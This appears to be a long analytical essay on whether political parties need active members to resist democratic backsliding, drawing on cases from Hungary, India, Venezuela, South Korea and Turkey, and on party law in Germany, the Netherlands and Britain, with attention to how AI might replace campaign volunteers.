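No dataset measures the charisma of every leader, so Hollyer and colleagues studied political outsiders, meaning leaders who had not previously held high national office, on the assumption that charisma often explains such a rapid rise. Of 936 leaders of democracies between 1950 and 2020, 79 were outsiders. A self-coup, in which an elected leader ends democracy and stays in power, was about 8.3 times as likely under an outsider. Outsiders' parties were also about a third of a standard deviation more personalised.

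That ratio rests on only 18 self-coups, eight of them under outsiders. Outsider status is a rough proxy for charisma, since charismatic leaders such as Barack Obama and India's Narendra Modi don't count as outsiders. Frantz and colleagues' index also takes into account whether a leader had held office before, so the two studies may partly be measuring the same thing.

The explanations differ most in what they imply for campaign work. If party elites give in to the leader because he is popular with voters, keeping thousands of volunteers and staff would make those elites little more likely to resist, unless the volunteers could win elections without him. But if elites give in because they have no careers or networks of their own, a party that keeps experienced people in independent posts has a better chance of resisting.

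### A huge membership did not protect India

India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) describes itself as the largest political party in the world. Others founded it, and Modi worked his way up through the party and its allied Hindu nationalist movement. He governed the state of Gujarat for over a decade before becoming prime minister in 2014. Carothers and Hartnett nonetheless count India among the countries where democracy has eroded, and said in 2024 that the erosion was continuing.

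Modi remained popular, partly because his supporters wanted the pro-Hindu policies he gave them. In the exit and voice model, members who like what the leader is doing gain nothing by leaving, so he need not fear losing them, however many there are. The BJP's members also give him a local presence that no television campaign could match.

India shows that a large membership isn't enough to restrain a leader, although one country can't show that members never do, and nobody knows how Modi would have governed with a smaller party. In *Parties versus Democracy*, Daly and Jones similarly warn that established parties can dismantle democracy after an outsider or an extremist wing takes them over.

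### Hungary under Orbán and Magyar

Viktor Orbán helped found Fidesz in 1988 and first became prime minister in 1998. After he lost the 2002 election, he rewrote the party's constitution to give himself control over the choice of local leaders, parliamentary candidates and the head of the parliamentary group. When Fidesz won a two-thirds majority in 2010, he could change the national constitution, and few colleagues were able to object. CNAS describes how he then weakened the Constitutional Court, the election commission and the independent media.

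The order of events fits Frantz and colleagues' argument well, because Orbán took control of his party years before he attacked the state. But in opposition he had also helped to organise "citizens' circles", a loose network of supporters that became the basis of the party's national organisation, according to Átlátszó (2025), a Hungarian investigative news site. He took control without getting rid of activists, and Fidesz's local organisation grew stronger while the party was hollow at the top. Resmini and Abbott (2024), in *What is to be Done?*, found that personalist parties also varied in Latin America, where some built strong local organisations and others built almost none.

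Péter Magyar, the challenger who finally defeated Orbán, was a Fidesz insider. He had held posts in the civil service and state-owned companies, and had been married to Orbán's justice minister, Judit Varga. He broke with the party in early 2024, after Hungary's president pardoned a man who had helped to cover up child abuse. According to OSW, a Polish research centre, he then turned a protest movement into a party, Tisza. Some Fidesz politicians said they saw themselves in him, which Direkt36's *The situation is tense* reports as one explanation for why the party failed to find his weak point.

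Magyar would probably score high on the index, since Tisza owed its rise to him and he had not had a long career in the party. On 12 April 2026 it won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament. Borbáth argues in *Explaining Tisza's Hungarian breakthrough* that Magyar's personal appeal was only part of the reason. Tisza also drew on a wide range of grievances, gave supporters a way to take part and campaigned intensively. Its local groups, called Tisza Islands, resembled Orbán's old citizens' circles. Magyar saw a use for local activists despite his huge following on social media.

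The early record of Magyar's government in Hungary is mostly good. In *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, Carothers (2026) credits it with serious democratic intentions. The government closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had used to intimidate civil society groups, and set up an agency to recover stolen public assets. Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts amendment to Fundamental Law* (2026) reports that parliament voted in June, by 135 to 50 with six abstentions, to limit prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit keeps Orbán from returning as prime minister, but it also applies to Magyar. I-CONnect's *Term Limits for the Prime Minister* notes that a lifetime limit is new in a parliamentary system.

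Other decisions look more like those of a personalist leader. Magyar announced that his brother-in-law would be justice minister, but the brother-in-law withdrew after critics alleged nepotism, two days before parliament elected Magyar prime minister, according to Lidovky.cz's *Viktátor skončil. Vyroste z nového premiéra Magyara „Pannonský Caligula“?*. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) criticised a rushed constitutional amendment to remove the country's president and the head of the Constitutional Court, saying it lacked safeguards and recalled the Fidesz era. Parliament adopted the wider package on 13 July, as Gizińska reports in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power* (2026). Nótin wrote in *Kettős szorításban Magyar Péter kormánya, utolérte a győzteseket fenyegető veszély* (Index, 2026) that Hungary would remain a charismatic "leader democracy" as long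 as its politics revolved around the prime minister.

Some of the same reforms strengthen the courts. The Constitutional Court can again fully review tax and budget laws, according to CMS's *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution*. Judges now nominate up to three candidates to run the courts' central office, the president proposes one, and parliament must confirm that candidate by a two-thirds vote. Tisza has enough seats to do this alone, though a two-thirds vote would normally require rival parties to agree. Tisza could also repeal the limit on Magyar's time in office.

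A constitutional change needs two-thirds of parliament's 199 votes, or 133, so nine of Tisza's 141 legislators could block one that Magyar wanted if the opposition also voted against it. This gives Tisza's legislators more formal power over him than most party members have over a leader. But many of them owe their seats to his popularity, and they have not worked together for long. If Magyar ever asks them to extend his time in office, their votes will show whether a new party built around one person can refuse him.

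## Whether parties need members to defend electoral and civil rights

Legislators in Hungary's ruling party can refuse their leader because he needs their votes. An opposition party usually cannot outvote the government, so it has to deter rule-breaking by other means, such as suing, exposing fraud or organizing mass protests. Some of these methods take tens of thousands of people, but others take a few dozen, so a party that lost its members could still use some of them.

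### Why violations go unpunished

Suppose a government cancels an election. Anyone who protests alone will achieve nothing and may go to prison, so each citizen wants to know how many others will come. If they all expect a small protest, they all stay at home, and the government succeeds even though most people oppose what it did. Political scientists call this a coordination problem. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modelled the defence of rights this way and argued that democracy is stable only if rulers find it in their own interest to respect its limits.

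An invented example shows what an organisation can change. Compared with staying at home, joining a protest that succeeds is worth 1 to a citizen, and joining one that fails costs her 3. If *p* is the chance that enough other people come, joining is worth

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3,

which is above zero only if *p* is more than 0.75. A citizen who puts the chance at 60 per cent stays at home. If a party she trusts then announces that 200,000 members have promised to come, she may raise her estimate to 80 per cent and go. She dislikes the government no more than before, and a failed protest is just as dangerous.

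The example assumes she gains something by taking part. If the protest restores the election, people who stayed at home can vote too, so each person is tempted to leave the protesting to others. An organisation can reduce this temptation if its members enjoy one another's company or would be embarrassed not to turn up.

### Which constitutional rights hold up in practice

The law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg have used this reasoning to explain why governments respect some constitutional rights more than others. They call a right organisational if people exercise it through an organisation. Their three examples are the right to form political parties, the right to unionise and freedom of religion. A ban on torture, by contrast, protects individuals, and the victims rarely belong to an organisation that can fight back. Newspapers, schools and hospitals have an interest in free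 speech, education and health care, but they lack a loyal membership.

Chilton and Versteeg (2016), in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, tested the idea on six political rights in 186 countries. Countries whose constitutions included organisational rights protected those rights better in practice, but there was no such link for individual rights. Their 2020 book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, covers eight rights in 194 countries from 1946 to 2016. As Chilton and Versteeg explain in *Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights*, they made four comparisons for each right:

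1. They compared countries that had the right in their constitution with countries that did not.
2. They compared each country in the five years before it adopted the right with the same country in the five years after.
3. They compared these changes with what happened over the same eleven years in countries that left that right alone.
4. They repeated the third comparison with a statistical model that allowed for other influences on how well a country protects the right.

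*Right to Form Political Parties*, a book chapter, reports that constitutional protection for parties was associated with more respect for party rights and higher levels of democracy. Workers' rights improved in countries that had just added a right to unionise to their constitutions, even though those rights were declining around the world. Adding free speech, freedom of movement or a ban on torture to a constitution made little difference to what governments did.

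Chilton and Versteeg also ran two survey experiments, which suggest that a constitution does little on its own to rouse the public. They told some people in Turkey that a ban on Wikipedia violated the constitution's free speech clause, and some Americans that torturing terrorist suspects violated the Bill of Rights. According to Dyevre (2023), in *Empirical Constitutional Studies*, telling them this barely changed support for either measure.

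The cross-country results are weaker evidence than the number of countries suggests, and Chilton and Versteeg acknowledge that the results cannot establish cause and effect. Many countries rewrote their constitutions in the 1990s, after the Cold War. A country leaving dictatorship would probably have given parties more freedom regardless of its new constitution, and statistical controls may not fully remove that problem. Dyevre adds that the book leaves out many rights, including the right to a fair trial, and that other researchers still need to replicate its results.

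In one of Chilton and Versteeg's case studies, dozens of new parties formed in Myanmar under a constitution that protected them, and they used it to defend their interests. The army still seized power in 2021. They compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a government down but may not stop it. Listing more rights doesn't seem to help. Chilton and Versteeg (2025) found that rights were less well protected in practice under new constitutions with many rights than under those with fewer.

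None of these tests measured how many members a party had. Part of the theory requires very few members, since even a tiny party can own property, hire a lawyer and sue in its own name. The rest depends on loyal members who will turn out when the leadership asks. The results fit either part, so they are good evidence that parties help to protect their own rights, but not that large parties do it better than small ones.

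### Whose rights parties defend

In *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, a mostly favourable review of the book, Linos questions whether "coordination" is the right word. Drivers don't much care which side of the road they use as long as everyone uses the same one, but in a dispute over rights, one side wins and the other loses. Linos also doubts that a vague promise of free speech does much to settle who is right. This matters for parties because a party can convince its own supporters that the government has violated rights, but the government's supporters may assume the party is just trying to win.

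Linos used the Covid-19 pandemic as an early test of the theory. In April 2020, 166 countries had closed all their schools, affecting more than 1.6 billion students. Parents were numerous and had good reason to object, but they had no national organisations and rarely went to court. Churches, mosques and synagogues sued and lobbied, and most American states exempted them from some distancing rules. But governments had restricted every kind of right, so Linos thought it was too early for a clear answer. She found the theory's prediction weaker for party rights than for religious and union rights.

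The comparison also shows a drawback of relying on organisations. Teachers' unions often pressed for remote teaching and shorter hours when parents wanted schools open. Linos concludes that organisations secure benefits at least for their own members, and that well-organised groups often gain at other people's expense. A party could likewise protect its own right to stand for election while ignoring everyone else's rights.

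A party's interests overlap most with the public's in elections. An opposition party that expects to win needs an honest count, and to defend its votes it must defend the people who cast them. It has much less to gain from defending a prisoner whom the police have tortured, especially if he cannot vote or most voters despise him. A ruling party may prefer weak rules, unless it expects to be in opposition one day. The claim that independent party members would protect people's rights is therefore more plausible for electoral rights than for the civil rights of unpopular groups.

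Rights may also depend on people outside parties. Dragu and Polborn argue that well-known laws help officials predict one another's behaviour. A police officer is more likely to refuse an illegal order if she expects her colleagues to refuse too. On this account, a party can help by making it obvious that an order is illegal, and it may be able to do so with one vote in parliament, even without a large membership.

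### Strong parties and the survival of democracy

Parties are part of the "protective belt" around democracy described in an essay discussed earlier, and some statistical evidence supports that idea. V-Dem, a research project that rates the world's political systems, reports that democracies are less likely to break down where parties and civil society are strong. The analysis covers 204 periods of democracy between 1900 and 2010, of which 83 ended in breakdown. A typical increase in party strength (one standard deviation) was associated with a 45 per cent lower risk of breakdown, but only 14 per cent lower after the researchers allowed for errors in the ratings. For civil society, the same adjustment reduced the figure only slightly, from 68 to 63 per cent.

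The measure of party strength covers permanent national organisations, local branches, ties to voters, distinct programmes and unity in the legislature. A party could score well on most of these with few members, so this research can't show whether members matter either. The smaller figure for parties also suggests that groups such as unions and human rights organisations might help defend electoral and civil rights if parties became weaker.

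In *Unity makes strength*, Panzano and Tomini (2026) studied 69 episodes since 2000 in which a democracy began to decline, looking for combinations of resistance that went with survival. Of these episodes, 43 ended without a breakdown. The most reliable combinations, which accounted for 20 of the survivals, joined resistance by courts or officials with peaceful protest and either foreign pressure or political resistance, meaning action by opposition parties or splits in the ruling party. Political resistance also went with survival in 15 cases where courts and officials did little and protesters avoided violence. Courts and officials acting alone accounted for only two survivals.

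Some democracies survived with hardly any organised resistance because the would-be autocrat was too weak to end democracy or had never planned to. The data come largely from press reports, which miss a lot in countries with little media coverage. Even so, they suggest that parties are most useful when they work with judges and protesters.

### How many people each kind of defence takes

A party can respond to an attack on rights in several ways, and AI could take over much more of the work in some than in others.

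| What the party does | People it needs | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sues the government | A few lawyers | Research the law and draft documents |
| Watches polling stations | At least one trusted person at each voting machine | Train the witnesses and answer their questions |
| Collects tally sheets | Many people to get the sheets, a few to check them | Read the sheets and add up the votes |
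| Votes in parliament | Enough legislators for a majority | Very little |
| Fills the streets | Very large crowds | Spread the word |

Street protest needs the most people. Chilton and Versteeg cite research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan finding that governments have most to fear from protests that draw at least 3.5 per cent of the population. In a country of 50 million, that is 1.75 million people. Very few parties have that many members, so most must also attract non-members. Members may matter most at the start, when others are waiting to see whether anyone will come.

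Legal action needs the fewest people, but it depends on a receptive judge. Chilton and Versteeg found little evidence that independent courts improve human rights, though Dyevre thinks their method had serious weaknesses.

### Venezuela's tally sheets

Venezuela's opposition expected the government to falsify the result of the presidential election of 28 July 2024. According to The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025), President Nicolás Maduro's side controlled the courts, the army and the electoral council. Judges had replaced the leaders of some opposition parties with government supporters. The opposition could register neither the winner of its primary, María Corina Machado, nor its second choice, so it had to run its third, Edmundo González.

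The voting machines themselves were reliable. After the polls close, each one prints a long tally sheet with the votes for every candidate, a QR code and space for signatures. Each party's representative has a legal right to a copy. As ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets* describes, the opposition had trained 90,000 representatives for about 30,000 machines, or three for each machine. The plan had five steps:

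1. The representatives got into the polling stations before voting began, often by showing officials the rules that allowed them in.
2. They stayed until the machine had printed its sheet, in some cases after 11 p.m.
3. They scanned the QR code with a custom-made app, which gave the campaign the figures immediately.
4. They or other volunteers took the paper by motorcycle, car or boat to places with special scanners.
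5. The campaign put the scans online, where voters could look up the sheet from their own machine.

The electoral council declared Maduro the winner with 51.2 per cent, but it published no results for individual polling stations. The opposition's tally sheets came from 81.7 per cent of polling stations. They gave González more than 7.3 million votes, or 67 per cent, according to Caracas Chronicles' *More Evidence Backs the Election Results Published by the Venezuelan Opposition* (2024).

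A rough calculation shows that the missing sheets could not have given Maduro the most votes. If 7.3 million votes were 67 per cent of the total on the available sheets, those sheets recorded about 10.9 million votes, of which 3.6 million went to Maduro and the minor candidates. The council put turnout at 59 per cent of the 21.4 million registered voters, or about 12.6 million people, which leaves 1.7 million votes on the missing sheets. Even if Maduro had won all of those and every vote for the minor candidates, he would have had only 5.3 million.

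The opposition needed many witnesses to make that argument. González had 67 per cent of the votes on the sheets the opposition held, so those sheets had to cover about three-quarters of all votes to guarantee him a majority (0.67 × 0.75 ≈ 0.5). If they had covered only 60 per cent, he would have been certain of 40 per cent of all votes, and the government could have said that the missing sheets changed the result.

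A random sample of a few hundred tally sheets would have been enough to estimate the result, but the opposition couldn't take one because officials kept its people out of some polling stations. International observers could not replace them, as the Carter Center's teams visited only 68 polling stations.

The government said the sheets were fakes. Kronick (2024) concluded in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition* that the paper trail nearly ruled this out, since the machines print a receipt for each voter as well as the tally sheets. Even Maduro's allies in Brazil and Colombia called for the full results. The volunteers had made the fraud very hard to deny, but Maduro still did not give up power, and the head of the National Assembly called for the arrest of Machado and González.

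### South Korea's night of martial law

South Korea's opposition stopped a power grab with far fewer people. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10:23 p.m. on 3 December 2024. By about 11 p.m. police were blocking the main gates of the National Assembly, and some legislators and staff climbed the walls to get in (Reuters, *South Korea's short-lived martial law*). At 11:28 p.m. the army announced a ban on political activity (Central Maine, *A timeline of anger bravery and defiance*, 2024).

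South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the legislature demands it. The Assembly has 300 seats, so the opposition needed 151 votes in the chamber before soldiers could clear it. To Vima's *The six hours of chaos that dragged South Korea into martial law* describes soldiers smashing windows while staff piled tables and chairs against the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers. The 190 legislators who got in, some of them from Yoon's own party, all voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave way within hours. The vote would have failed if police and soldiers had kept out another 40.

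The party staff had ordinary office jobs. Park Taejin, for example, was chief of staff to the leader of a small opposition party. According to Asia Business Daily's *Chief Park Taejin Stands Against Martial Law Troops at the National Assembly*, he and other aides argued with the police at the entrance to the National Assembly and forced their way in just before midnight. Aides like these write speeches, do research and answer letters, which is the kind of work AI does best. A party that had replaced most of them with AI would have had fewer people inside the building that night.

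Members were less important, at least in the first few hours. Newsday reports that the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey to the Assembly and urged people to go there. He could reach the public without relying on party branches. Crowds gathered outside and clashed with police, but many of those who came may never have belonged to a party.

South Koreans also knew that this kind of resistance could work. Panzano and Tomini point out that mass protests had pushed the parties into impeaching an earlier president, Park Geun-hye, whose own party split over the vote. That experience probably helped people expect that others would come, which is necessary to solve the coordination problem.

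### Turkey's main opposition party

Turkey's government has relied on courts rather than soldiers. The Republican People's Party (CHP), the country's oldest party, came first in the local elections of March 2024. Since then the authorities have detained or arrested more than 20 of its mayors and hundreds of municipal officials, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish court suspends CHP leadership, reinstates former chairman Kılıçdaroğlu*. Ekrem İmamoğlu, Istanbul's mayor and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's main rival, has been in prison since March 2025, despite large protests after his arrest.

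A separate case threatened the party's leadership. At a congress in November 2023, delegates had replaced the long-serving leader, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, with Özgür Özel. Lütfü Savaş, a former CHP mayor, sued, alleging that Özel's side had bought votes and pressured delegates, which the party denied. The CHP held another congress in September 2025, which re-elected Özel, and a court dismissed the case the next month because the new vote had made it moot. The delegates' ability to meet and vote again thus protected the leadership for a while.

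On 21 May 2026 an appeals court overturned that decision, annulled the 2023 congress, suspended Özel and the party's executive, and put Kılıçdaroğlu back in charge. BirGün's *Trustee appointed for the opposition* (2026) reports that the court also annulled the party's 2023 Istanbul congress. The party called its members to its headquarters in Ankara, and hundreds came, according to The National's *Turkish court overturns opposition leader Ozgur Ozel's election* (2026). Özel said he would stay in the building until the members decided who should lead them.

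The ruling also divided the party. *Turkish opposition CHP factions clash after court reinstates Kilicdaroglu as chairman*, a report from the state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, describes each side accusing the other of taking over the party illegitimately. Kılıçdaroğlu's supporters said the court had restored legality. In July, Özel was still waiting for a higher court to hear the appeal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Özel calls on high court to reverse CHP convention ruling*.

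A criminal case over the same congress ended in November. The court sentenced nine defendants, including İmamoğlu, to two years and one month in prison, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *CHP'nin 38. Olağan Kurultayı'ndaki usulsüzlük iddialarına ilişkin davada karar açıklandı* (2026). *Verdict announced in the CHP convention case! Political ban for Ekrem İmamoğlu* (2026) reports that the court also banned them from politics and acquitted three others, including the mayor of İzmir.

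Chilton and Versteeg count a party's legal status as one of its strengths, but in Turkey it also allowed the courts to intervene. Judges can give a party's name, headquarters and bank account to a different leader, as they did with opposition parties in Venezuela. The same order would presumably transfer the party's voter database and AI tools, but it could not transfer the members' loyalty. An ousted leader whose campaign ran mostly on software at headquarters would have very little left, while one with thousands of active supporters could keep organising them.

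But the CHP's case also shows that loyal members may not be enough. They could fill a building for an evening, but they could not overturn an appeals court's ruling, and some prominent members sided with Kılıçdaroğlu. A united party would have been harder to take over, whatever its size.

### Whether campaign work supplies the defenders

The worry about AI taking over campaign work would be more serious if the people who defend elections first joined a party to do that work. A student who spends a summer canvassing gets to know local organisers, who may later ask her to spend election day at a polling station. If a chatbot does the canvassing, she may never meet them.

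Venezuela offers some support for the view that parties need members to defend electoral rights. The Miami Herald reports that the law let approved campaign volunteers observe the voting and take home the printouts. The opposition's local campaign groups, called *comanditos*, had witnesses at each voting machine, lookouts outside and people to carry the printouts away. The Carter Center found that opposition candidates relied heavily on volunteers because they had little money. If they had had cheap AI to run the campaign, they might have recruited fewer volunteers.

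The effect could be large. Suppose one campaign volunteer in five is willing to be a witness. The opposition would then need 450,000 volunteers to find 90,000 witnesses. If AI cut the number of volunteers by half, the opposition would still have 45,000 witnesses, enough for all 30,000 machines. If AI cut it by 80 per cent, the opposition would have 18,000 witnesses, enough for only 60 per cent of the machines, well below the three-quarters it needed to put González's majority beyond doubt.

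But Venezuela shows only that the same people did both jobs. Many of them might have volunteered as witnesses even if nobody had asked them to canvass, because they badly wanted Maduro to lose. The opposition also trained the witnesses in special workshops, so it did not depend on what they had learned from campaigning. In earlier elections, infighting and poor organisation had often kept it from collecting the tally sheets, which suggests plenty of supporters was not enough.

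A party could also recruit witnesses directly. Team Mirai, whose app gives people points for putting up posters, could just as easily use it to ask them to watch a polling station. Other groups can also provide witnesses. In Slovakia's 1998 election, a civic network called OKO '98 supplied volunteer poll watchers, and the opposition parties defeated Vladimír Mečiar, a prime minister who had been undermining democracy.

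Researchers could test whether campaigning produces defenders by following new volunteers for several years and recording who becomes a witness, a party official or a protest organiser. They would need to compare these volunteers with similar party supporters who never campaigned. If the campaigners were no more likely to take on these roles later, automating their work would do little harm to the supply of witnesses.

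### What AI could add

AI could make a party's remaining members more effective. After the Venezuelan opposition released its scans of tally sheets, the Associated Press extracted the figures from 96 per cent of them, and the other 4 per cent were too poor to read, according to PBS's *AP review vote tallies provided by Venezuela opposition casts doubt*. Software that reads such scans could compare thousands of sheets overnight and flag a polling station where more people voted than were registered. A witness whom an official refused to let in could ask a chatbot which rule to show him.

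AI could also help a small party prepare a case if it can't afford many lawyers. This would be most useful where judges are independent but legal advice is expensive. In Turkey, the CHP was able to argue its case, and its problem was the courts' decisions.

Software can't check a tally sheet that nobody has collected. In Venezuela, a person had to enter the polling station, refuse to leave and walk out with the sheet. AI may even make those people more important, because image generators can produce convincing fakes. If a government published thousands of forged sheets, scans alone might persuade nobody, and the opposition would need the signed originals and witnesses willing to say where they got them.

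## Whether party law can keep leaders answerable to members

If AI makes members less useful to party leaders, the law could still require leaders to have members and let them make decisions. Party law covers how parties register, organise, raise money and campaign. Germany regulates parties' internal affairs in detail, the Netherlands is debating whether to regulate them more, and Britain leaves them mostly to the parties. US courts have struck down such rules.

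### Germany's duty of internal democracy

Article 21 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, lets people found parties freely but requires each party's internal organisation to follow democratic principles. The Parties Act of 1967 requires each party to have written statutes, regional branches and a congress of members or delegates that meets at least every two years. The congress adopts the programme and elects the leadership by secret ballot. Members or their delegates also choose parliamentary candidates by secret ballot. A leader who wants to expel a critic has to convince a party tribunal, and the critic can then challenge an expulsion in the ordinary courts.

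Much of the enforcement of party law comes from members who sue, and courts can also intervene after an election. In 1993 Hamburg's constitutional court annulled the 1991 state election because the CDU had chosen its candidates undemocratically, and the city had to vote again.

A leader can follow these rules on paper and still avoid answering to members. The Parties Act lets a party turn down an applicant without giving a reason. Sahra Wagenknecht's BSW, which she founded in January 2024 and named after herself, had admitted only a few hundred members by its first congress. A leader could also use AI to keep up branches that barely exist, with software writing the newsletter and answering members' emails while a handful of loyalists held the local posts and went to the congress as delegates. Every vote could be secret and on time, but the law can't ensure that anyone runs against the leader.

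Where a party has active members, a congress can remove even a founder. In July 2015 members of the AfD voted out Bernd Lucke, one of the party's founders, and the party moved further to the right. Lucke was answerable to his members, but that did not make the AfD better at defending other people's rights.

### The Dutch membership rules

Since 1989 a Dutch party has had to be an association to register its name for the ballot, so it needs members, statutes, a board and a general meeting. To get a subsidy, it needs at least 1,000 voting members who each pay €12 or more a year, and the amount depends partly on how many members it has. The PVV's only members are Wilders and his foundation, so it qualifies for the ballot but not for the subsidy.

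The Dutch government sent parliament a bill on political parties on 12 May 2025, according to the Ministry of the Interior's *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026). The bill would keep these conditions and require parties to publish their statutes and how they choose candidates, but it would not require them to have members. In its *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026), the government argues that a minimum number of members is a poor measure of internal democracy, and that the Netherlands has no agreed definition of the term.

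Two MPs want to go further. Sneller and Mohandis (2026), in *Gewijzigd amendement van de leden Sneller en Mohandis*, propose that every party standing for the lower house or the European Parliament must:

- admit anyone who meets the conditions in its statutes, with narrow exceptions for people who hold office in another party
- accept only people as members, which rules out foundations
- give each member an equal vote
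- let members propose changes to the programme and the candidate list, and have the general meeting adopt both

A new regulator would check each party's statutes every year. Before an election, it would also check that the party meeting had adopted the programme and the candidate list and that members had been able to propose changes. Members would have to go to court if an amendment they had passed was missing from the final text or if a count was disputed, because the regulator would not handle those complaints.

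The Raad van State (2026), the council that advises on Dutch legislation, found several ways around an earlier version of the amendment. A party could write membership conditions so strict that only a small group qualified, or use its statutes to deny members control over important parts of the programme and the list. Members might also vote on a general statement of aims once every four years while the leadership wrote the manifesto for each election. Sneller and Mohandis kept most of this flexibility because they want parties to be free to organise as they choose.

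AI would make the remaining steps easy. A leader could admit a thousand admirers, hold the meeting online and have a chatbot send each of them a persuasive case against every amendment. The regulator would pass the party because members had proposed amendments and voted on them.

The proposal may not survive. The Raad van State called exclusion from elections too far-reaching, and Sneller and Mohandis responded by delaying the penalty for five years. The government wants the law to take effect on 1 January 2028, according to *Niederlande*, a report on the news site f-news.de, so the penalty could not apply before 2033. Debate is due to begin on 7 December 2026. Two governing parties, the VVD and the CDA, expressed doubts three days before that date, as Darroch reports in *VVD and CDA cast doubt on bill* (2026). One CDA legislator suggested fines instead. Fines would be less drastic, but a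 party with rich backers could keep paying them instead of complying.

### How a subsidy changes the incentive to recruit

A subsidy for each member gives a leader a reason to recruit even if AI does the members' work. Suppose each member pays €20 a year and costs the party €10 in administration, and the leader would pay €25 a year to avoid having one more person who can vote against him. The table shows what an extra member is then worth to the leader, using invented figures.

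| Situation | Dues | Work | Subsidy | Administration | Lost control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | €20 | €30 | €0 | −€10 | −€25 | €15 |
| AI does most of the work | €20 | €5 | €0 | −€10 | −€25 | −€10 |
| AI, with a subsidy | €20 | €5 | €20 | −€10 | −€25 | €10 |
| AI, with a subsidy and powerless members | €20 | €5 | €20 | −€10 | €0 | €35 |

When AI does the campaign work that members used to do, members become a burden to the party, but the subsidy makes recruiting them worthwhile again. The subsidy also means that the party loses €40 of income instead of €20 when a member leaves. In the exit and voice model, this makes members' loyalty more valuable.

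A leader does best when his party has members who can't decide anything. A subsidy that depends only on the number of members rewards him for recruiting people and does nothing to stop him from taking away their votes. The Dutch condition that members must have voting rights helps a little, though the party still decides what they vote on.

Matching small payments works in much the same way. If the state adds a euro for every euro a person pays, up to €20, then 1,000 members paying €20 each bring in €20,000 of public money, while one donor giving €20,000 brings in only €20. A higher cap gives a leader more reason to court large donors. Germany adds 45 cents per euro to the first €3,300 a person gives each year in dues and donations. A donor who gives the full €3,300 therefore brings in €1,485 of public money, as much as 165 members who pay €20 each.

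A party could also cheat by having a backer secretly refund members' fees. Refunding a €12 fee to 10,000 people would cost the backer €120,000, and the party would collect €120,000 in fees and, at €20 a member, another €200,000 in subsidy. Dutch law requires each member to have clearly stated a wish to join, but AI could easily write 10,000 different applications and answer an auditor's emails in 10,000 names. Auditors would have to check bank payments and identities, and even these checks would not catch real people who had agreed to take part.

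The Dutch experience suggests that most parties will admit members to get public money, but a leader who values control highly enough will not. Sneller and Mohandis acknowledge that the 1,000-member threshold has not led every party to admit members. Schou (2025), in *Political parties and democracy*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, warns that subsidies can distance parties from citizens. Tying subsidies to membership reduces that risk if the members are real.

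### Who controls Reform UK

Reform UK's leader, Nigel Farage, used to hold eight of the 15 shares in the company that ran the party, enough to win any vote, according to Searchlight's *Tice sliced and diced as Farage and Yusuf tighten grip on Reform* (2025). In February 2025 the party's chairman, Zia Yusuf, announced that Farage had handed ownership to the members.

The new company, Reform 2025 Ltd, has guarantors instead of shareholders. They promise to contribute if the company is wound up, and they control its important decisions. Farage and Yusuf were the only two guarantors when it was set up, according to Left Foot Forward's *Nigel Farage sets up a new private company for Reform UK* (2025). They were still its two directors that May, when critics accused Yusuf of a power grab, as DeSmog's *Reform Chair Zia Yusuf Accused of ‘Power Grab’ Through New Constitution* (2025) reports. Paying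 a subscription to a party of this kind does not automatically make someone a member of the company in law.

Under the constitution that Reform UK agreed in September 2024, members vote on policy at the annual conference, but only to advise the board. They can also call an extraordinary general meeting, according to Gold Radio's *Nigel Farage relinquishes majority control of Reform UK* (2025). To force a vote of no confidence in the leader, half of all members must demand one in writing, according to the BBC's *Nigel Farage gives up ownership of Reform UK*. The board, rather than the membership, then votes on the leader within 14 days. The leader and the chairman sit on the board alongside elected members, councillors and MPs, according to GB News' *Nigel Farage could be FORCED OUT of Reform*. The party's MPs could also demand a vote, but only once there were more than 100 of them, and at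 the time there were five.

If Reform UK has the 270,000 members it claims, a challenge to Nigel Farage's leadership would take 135,000 letters. No Podemos proposal ever reached a much lower threshold of about 49,000. Reform members would also struggle to tell how close they were, because the party's filings omit its total membership, as LabourList noted. Ben Habib, a former deputy leader who had left the party, welcomed the end of Farage's ownership but thought the constitution made his position "virtually unassailable".

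The party adopted a constitution in September 2025, so some of these terms may have changed. It is still a company, but it now has member conferences and voting rights "up to a point", according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026).

British law does little to keep party leaders answerable to members. A party has to register its officers and file a constitution with the Electoral Commission, but it can decide what members may vote on. If the leadership breaks the party's own rules, members can sue.

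Control of the company also affects who controls the data. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues describe how Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats built their voter databases with help from consultants and data brokers. Such a database normally belongs to the organisation that compiled it or holds the contract, not to the people listed in it. A member can ask to see her own record but can't demand other members' addresses to organise a challenge.

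A leader could go further and put the voter database and AI tools into a company he owns, which would lease them to the party. If members then removed him, the party could lose the means to fight the next election. A law requiring parties to own their membership and voter data could prevent this, as well as disputes like the Five Star Movement's over its membership list. The law could also give leadership candidates a way to contact every member.

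### Labels for automated campaigning

The EU's rules on political advertising have applied since October 2025. An advertisement must show who paid for it, how much they spent and which election it concerns. A campaign may use personal data to target people online only if they have given separate, explicit consent, and it may not profile them using sensitive data such as their political views. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required labels on deepfakes and some AI-generated texts on matters of public interest, according to The Decoder. National authorities enforce both sets of rules.

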